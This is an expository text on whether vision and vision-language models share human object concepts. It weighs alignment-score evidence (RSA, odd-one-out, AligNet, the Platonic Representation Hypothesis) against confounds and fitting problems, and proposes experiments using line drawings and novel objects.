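Some developers, including OpenAI, have trained VLMs to decline to identify real people by their faces, so a model that won't name the politician in a caricature may still have recognized the face. A test could instead ask which of several photographs shows the same person. Using people the model doesn't know would also keep it from relying on names.

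## What does a high alignment score prove?

Much of the evidence that models share human concepts comes from alignment scores, such as those from representational similarity analysis (RSA) and the odd-one-out task. A high score shows that the model and people group the tested images in much the same way, but not which properties of the images each relies on. If people group rabbits with cats by body shape and a model groups them by fur, the match still raises the score.

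### Which models group objects as people do

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested many vision models on the odd-one-out task, using 1.46 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The noise ceiling was about 67%.

Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately did not agree with people noticeably more; the correlation was only 0.10. Larger networks and newer designs did not agree with people more either. The training objective and the training images did make a difference. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives had quite different scores, while networks of different designs trained with the same objective had similar ones.

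A model might contain the information that people use but give it too little weight. To allow for this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a table of weights $W$ to some of the human choices and computed the similarity of two images as

$$S_{ij}=(Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the model's representations. The weights can stretch some directions of the representation and shrink others. The researchers then tested the model on objects that they had not used for the fitting. CLIP-type models and a very large vision transformer reached 60% to 61.5%. The same weights also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity, so they did not just capture quirks of the odd-one-out task.

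The models trained with captions all scored about the same, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers therefore doubted that more data would close the remaining gap. Agreement was good for animals and food but poor for things related to sports or royalty. One would expect this of models that rely on appearance, since a tennis racket and a ball belong together because of what people do with them.

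### Training models on human similarity

If ordinary training doesn't produce human-like similarities, developers can train for them directly. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) first adjusted one model, the teacher, to predict which image people would pick as the odd one out and how uncertain they would be. They used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, then made 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each photograph was the odd one out. The researchers called the resulting dataset AligNet and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities.

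They also collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, to test three kinds of distinction. Coarse triplets contain three very different things, fine triplets contain three things of the same general kind, and class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another.

| Triplets | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
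| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, many models could tell categories apart about as well as people but were poor at picking the odd one out of three very different things. In one ordinary vision transformer, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After the training, the lizard representations were closer to those of other animals.

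Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model with the majority answer, which a model can match more consistently than an individual person does. The scores above human agreement therefore don't mean that the models were more human than people.

The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before the training, it barely correlated with how long people took to answer on coarse triplets (0.18 at most), but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5. Two VLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better models without AligNet training. Both are now well behind the strongest models.

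The researchers trained the models to agree with people, so the higher agreement isn't evidence that models acquire human concepts by themselves. The effect on other tasks is more informative. When the models had to learn new categories from one labeled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also improved when the test photographs showed different subtypes of a category from the training photographs, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify. So organizing objects more as people do seems to help a model recognize new instances, which having a concept requires. The last two tests used photographs, so they don't show whether the models also got better at recognizing drawings.

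### Human-like dimensions

A single score may not show whether a model and people agree for the same reasons, so some researchers look at the dimensions behind the similarities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues (2025) collected odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects from people, from the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early vision-language model. For each group, they found 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals or has a fine-grained pattern. The models' dimensions also aligned well with people's, and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

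Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, obtained a similar result with 360 photographs of rocks. They asked VLMs to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, and used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. They then rotated and rescaled this space to match the human one. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.75 on the last of these.

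The researchers also used these spaces to predict how people who had studied rock types would classify 120 rocks. The spaces derived from GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave better predictions than the one derived from people's similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perception. This is plausible because most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings.

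Lightness, grain and shininess are surface properties that are a good guide to the type of rock. In a line drawing of a rabbit, they are missing or misleading. A model could closely match people's judgments about rocks and still be unable to recognize the drawing.

### Do models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason to expect models to become alike. Photographs and sentences both reflect the same world, so models that learn enough from either should arrive at the same statistical description of it. If the hypothesis is right and human vision arrives at the same description, capable models should come to share human concepts without anyone training them to.

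Huh and colleagues compared models by their nearest neighbors. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of $k$ images closest to image $i$ in model $A$, and $N_B(i)$ the corresponding set in model $B$, the alignment over $n$ images is

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more similar to one another than weaker ones were. Another comparison used language models that processed captions and vision models that processed the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar tended to match the pictures the vision models represented as similar.

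The highest alignment between language and vision was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If $k$ is 10, fewer than two of ten neighbors match on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human abilities, which could make models more similar to each other and to humans regardless of what the world is like.

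In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that many of the alignment scores used to measure convergence rise with a model's size even when the models have no real similarity. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity. Many researchers also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances for a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

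To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's images, so that any remaining alignment was accidental, and compared the real score with the scores after shuffling. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The models still matched on which images were neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors were. Neighbor scores are less vulnerable to accidental alignment because two unrelated models share only $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbors by chance, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,000 images.

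Whether models converge overall is still an open question. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove the evidence of overall convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models do converge in the large-scale pattern of which items are related, but much less so when the measure requires them to agree on distances.

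The choice of layer can also distort comparisons between models and people. Pajot and colleagues searched each network for the layer that best matched people's perception of geometric shapes. It was always the last layer in CNNs, but a middle layer in vision transformers trained with captions. Fixing one layer in advance would have put some networks at a disadvantage, but searching gives deeper networks more chances to match people by accident.

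Even if models converge on one another, they may not be converging on people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that making networks larger did not make their similarities more human-like. Models may also resemble one another because they learn from similar collections of images. Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure is real but doubt that it reveals a deeper level of reality, since all the data come from human brains and human surroundings.

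### Same choices, different dimensions

Mahner and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 and people make the same odd-one-out choices for the same reasons. Using the same statistical method for both, they found 68 dimensions behind people's choices and 70 behind 20 million choices by the network. The similarities computed from the two sets of dimensions had a Pearson correlation of 0.55.

For each dimension, two raters looked at the highest-scoring images without knowing where the dimension came from. They judged whether it was mainly semantic (about what things are or what they are for), mainly visual (such as "round" or "green") or a mixture. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captions, but it was still present.

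Even dimensions that looked alike could differ in what they covered. People's animal dimension was consistently high for animals, but the closest dimension in the network was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. The human and network dimensions for stringlike things matched in the clearest cases, but the network's dimension also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

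The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of triplets, the network and people rejected the same object but relied on quite different dimensions. These triplets all count as agreement in an odd-one-out score.

However, the semantic dimensions may partly reflect the task. People asked which of three objects is the odd one out may think about what the objects are for, even if they recognize them by sight alone. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that human object recognition may also have a visual bias. Their results are therefore good evidence that VGG-16 organizes objects differently from people, but weaker evidence that it recognizes them differently.

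### When shape and texture vary together

*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show that two systems can get a high RSA score even if they classify objects in entirely different ways. This can happen when the features they use vary together in the test images.

For example, suppose that a person judges objects only by shape and a model judges them only by texture, and that one number is enough to describe each property. The shape scores are 1 for a rabbit, 2 for a cat, 6 for a teapot and 9 for a cup. The texture scores, which run from smooth to furry, are 10 for the rabbit, 8 for the cat, 3 for the stoneware teapot and 0 for the glass cup. The dissimilarity of two objects is the difference between their scores.

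| Pair | Person (shape) | Model (texture) | Model, surfaces exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit–cat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| rabbit–teapot | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| rabbit–cup | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| cat–teapot | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| cat–cup | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| teapot–cup | 3 | 3 | 7 |

With the ordinary objects, the person and the model rank the six pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. They would also pick the same odd one out in every triplet. Alignment is perfect by either measure, even though the model has no information about shape and the person ignores texture.

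The last column shows what happens if the rabbit is made of glass, the teapot has rabbit fur, the cup is stoneware and the cat stays as it was. The person's table doesn't change, because the shapes are the same. The squared rank differences between the person's table and the model's new one add up to 48, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times48}{210}\approx-0.37.$$

If the rabbit and the cup trade surfaces instead, and so do the cat and the teapot, the correlation is still 0.89, because both animals now have hard surfaces and both vessels have fur. Putting the wrong texture on each object doesn't separate texture from shape if the textures still group the objects the same way the shapes do.

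In real photographs, many features vary together in this way. Animals have fur, curved outlines and natural backgrounds, while tools have smooth surfaces and straight edges and tend to appear indoors. Dujmovic and colleagues argue that the image collections researchers have used to compare networks with the brain probably contain such confounds. A high score on photographs alone can't show which features a network uses.

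Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit in a network responds to both rabbits and furry slippers. It might represent rabbits and respond to slippers by mistake, or it might represent "rabbit or furry slipper" and be right every time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation, including those used to support the platonic hypothesis, can't distinguish between these possibilities. It suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

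### Low scores between similar systems

Alignment scores can also be too low. In a network that computes both a simple feature and a complicated one, most of the activity may represent the simple one, which then dominates the comparison. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes two networks that had both learned to compute whether sums were odd or even. They looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features.

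A network can often do the same job with many different internal arrangements. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that representations equally good for a task can produce different similarity tables, and that a network's table can drift during training as a result. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, for networks without nonlinear steps, RSA reliably reflects whether two networks compute the same thing only if some constraint leaves a single possible similarity table.

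An RSA score, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a model has a human concept.

### Flexible fitting and the wrong model

Fitting a table of weights, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in 2022, makes models agree much better with people, but it also makes the models harder to tell apart. The table for a representation with $p$ numbers has $p^2$ weights, so a representation with 1,000 numbers needs a million.

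Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted each of 20 vision models to the human odd-one-out choices, then used one of the models to generate artificial choices that were as inconsistent as people's. Next, they fitted new weights for all 20 models, including the one that had generated the choices, to these artificial data. If the procedure works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best.

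With 4.2 million triplets for fitting, the model that had generated the data came first in fewer than 80% of the simulations. With 100,000 triplets, closer to the size of an ordinary experiment, it came first in fewer than half. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the procedure is informative, but its errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, based on a ResNet-50, often came first when another model had generated the data.

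Avitan and Golan traced part of the problem to the fitting, because the models whose similarities had to change most to match people were the hardest to identify afterwards. Limiting the number of weights made the right model easier to identify, but all the models then predicted people less well. When the researchers grouped 30 models by whether they had learned from labels, captions or neither, the procedure identified the right group only 74% of the time.

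This most weakens the 2022 study's conclusion about models trained with captions. Their high scores came from fitted weights, and a small lead in such a comparison isn't good evidence that they work more like people. The finding that the training objective matters more than the design isn't affected, because it also held without any fitting. The problem is worse in a real experiment than in the simulations, because the human visual system isn't one of the candidate models.

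### Similarity depends on context

An ordinary model gives each image one fixed representation, so the similarity between two images is fixed too. People's judgments of similarity depend on what they are asked. They would group a drawn rabbit with a photographed rabbit when asked what the pictures show, but with a drawn cup when asked how the pictures were made.

To let similarity depend on a context image $c$, Born and colleagues computed it as

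$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^{\top}A_c\,x_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the adjusted representations of the two images and a small network works out the table of weights $A_c$ from the context image. This improved the prediction of people's odd-one-out choices by up to 15% compared with a version that ignored context.

The improvement also appeared in models that had already been trained with AligNet, so even a model trained to match human similarity judgments misses part of how people judge similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues had listed this as a limitation of AligNet. This gap makes a single alignment score harder to interpret, because a model could match people's judgments averaged over many contexts without being able to adjust to each context as people do.

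### Similarity between drawings

Nearly all of these comparisons use photographs. Mukherjee and Rogers (2025), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, instead asked people how similar line drawings were to each other, some of recognizable objects and others of novel, abstract ones. They then tested how well five networks explained the judgments.

For recognizable objects, people based their judgments mainly on category, and the networks' representations explained little beyond that. For abstract drawings, the networks explained a significant part of people's judgments that nothing else in the analysis did. In both cases, a vision transformer trained on images and their descriptions did best.

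"Added little" has a specific meaning here. Suppose that knowing only the categories of the drawings explains 60% of the variation in people's judgments, and that knowing both the categories and the network's similarities explains 62%. The network's unique contribution is

$$R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{category}}=0.62-0.60=0.02.$$

A network would contribute little if it recognized none of the drawings, but also if it recognized every drawing and grouped them perfectly by category, because it would then only repeat what the categories already explain. So the small contribution for recognizable sketches isn't enough to determine whether the networks recognized them.

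*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, an older study of photographs, reports that the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 explained people's similarity judgments better than most descriptions of the objects' visual features, but not better than descriptions of their categories. This suggests that the networks had not fully captured the categories people use, because otherwise they should have done at least as well as the category descriptions.

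The results for drawings fit those of Mahner and colleagues. Networks predict people's comparisons fairly well when a drawing has no familiar category, because people then have to compare how things look. The predictions are less accurate when people recognize a rabbit, because they also use what they know about rabbits. Training with descriptions seems to help, though the networks probably also differed in their training images.

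### The dispute over *Deep Problems*

These doubts are part of a wider argument about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. In 2023 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision", by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, together with many replies. Bowers and colleagues objected to the common claim that deep networks are the best available models of human object recognition. That claim rested largely on how well networks predict people's errors and brain activity for collections of images. They argued that such collections do not test which features produce the good predictions. As *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) summarizes their position, networks can look similar to the brain even if they use different features. Bowers and colleagues also questioned whether evolution optimized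 human vision for classifying objects.

Bowers and colleagues also argued that networks explain almost none of the findings from psychological experiments on vision. Psychologists usually change one thing at a time, such as the arrangement of an object's parts, and see what happens to recognition. Bowers and colleagues wanted modelers to explain these results instead of competing for the highest prediction score.

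The researchers who replied disagreed about what follows from this. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others complained that Bowers and colleagues had rejected the leading models without offering a better one. They proposed adding more comparisons, including psychological ones, to shared public benchmarks so that every model faces the same tests. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a different one. They also pointed out that networks can make predictions for any image, which most psychological theories can't.

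Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos criticized both hype and pessimism about neural networks. They argued that networks change quickly, so a limitation may be gone in the next generation. Research on how networks handle the arrangement of parts supports this argument. In 2018 networks seemed unable to use an object's overall shape, but SigLIP and DINOv2 later did well on visual anagrams, which test this ability.

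Yet that example also supports Bowers and colleagues on method, because researchers discovered both the failure and the later success by rearranging an object's parts while controlling other features. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had given little sign of either. The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests, since a public benchmark can include controlled experiments, and several of the replies were in favor of them.

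### Experiments that could separate concepts from correlates

Dujmovic and colleagues recommend combining RSA with images that researchers have altered for a theoretical reason. In the rabbit and teapot example, the most thorough approach would be to combine each of the four shapes with each of the four surfaces, making 16 images. Across the 120 pairs of these images, differences in shape would have a Pearson correlation of only −0.11 with differences in texture, so a model that used only texture could no longer get a high score by accident.

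The same design works for drawings. Researchers could show each of many objects as a photograph, a line drawing, a sparse sketch and a child's drawing, and compute separate tables for category, style and outline. The drawings should not all trace the photographs, or outline would again vary together with category. Misleading pairs would also help, such as drawings of a rabbit and a hand in the same pose. A model that relies on outline would group the rabbit with the hand, while one that relies on category would group it with other rabbits in different poses.

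Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the candidate models disagree. With random images, many models make the same predictions, and even millions of human choices do little to separate them. Guo and colleagues used this approach successfully on faces. For sketches, one could start with a drawing that all the models recognize and alter its lines until some models classify it as a rabbit and others as a dog. People's answers would then support one group of models over the other.

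Researchers can also intervene inside the model. If a model recognizes sketched rabbits by their long ears and the way the ears join the head, removing that information from its representations should make it fail on those sketches but not on sketched cups. Doshi and colleagues did something similar when they blocked the exchange of information between distant image patches in DINOv2. Unlike a correlation, such an experiment can show that a model uses a feature.

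A model may still have seen very similar drawings before, so the most direct test would use objects that neither people nor models have seen. Researchers could design a few dozen kinds of three-dimensional object, each with its own arrangement of parts, and vary their surfaces so that texture doesn't predict the kind. They would show people and models the same photographs of some examples, then ask them to pick out new examples in line drawings, sparse sketches and caricatures. For a fair comparison, the models should already have learned from drawings of other things.

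If a model recognized the line drawings but not the sketches that kept only the arrangement of the parts, it would have learned the new objects' local contours but not their overall shape. If it also recognized those sketches, and was unsure about the same ones that people were, familiar textures or memorized drawings could not explain its success.
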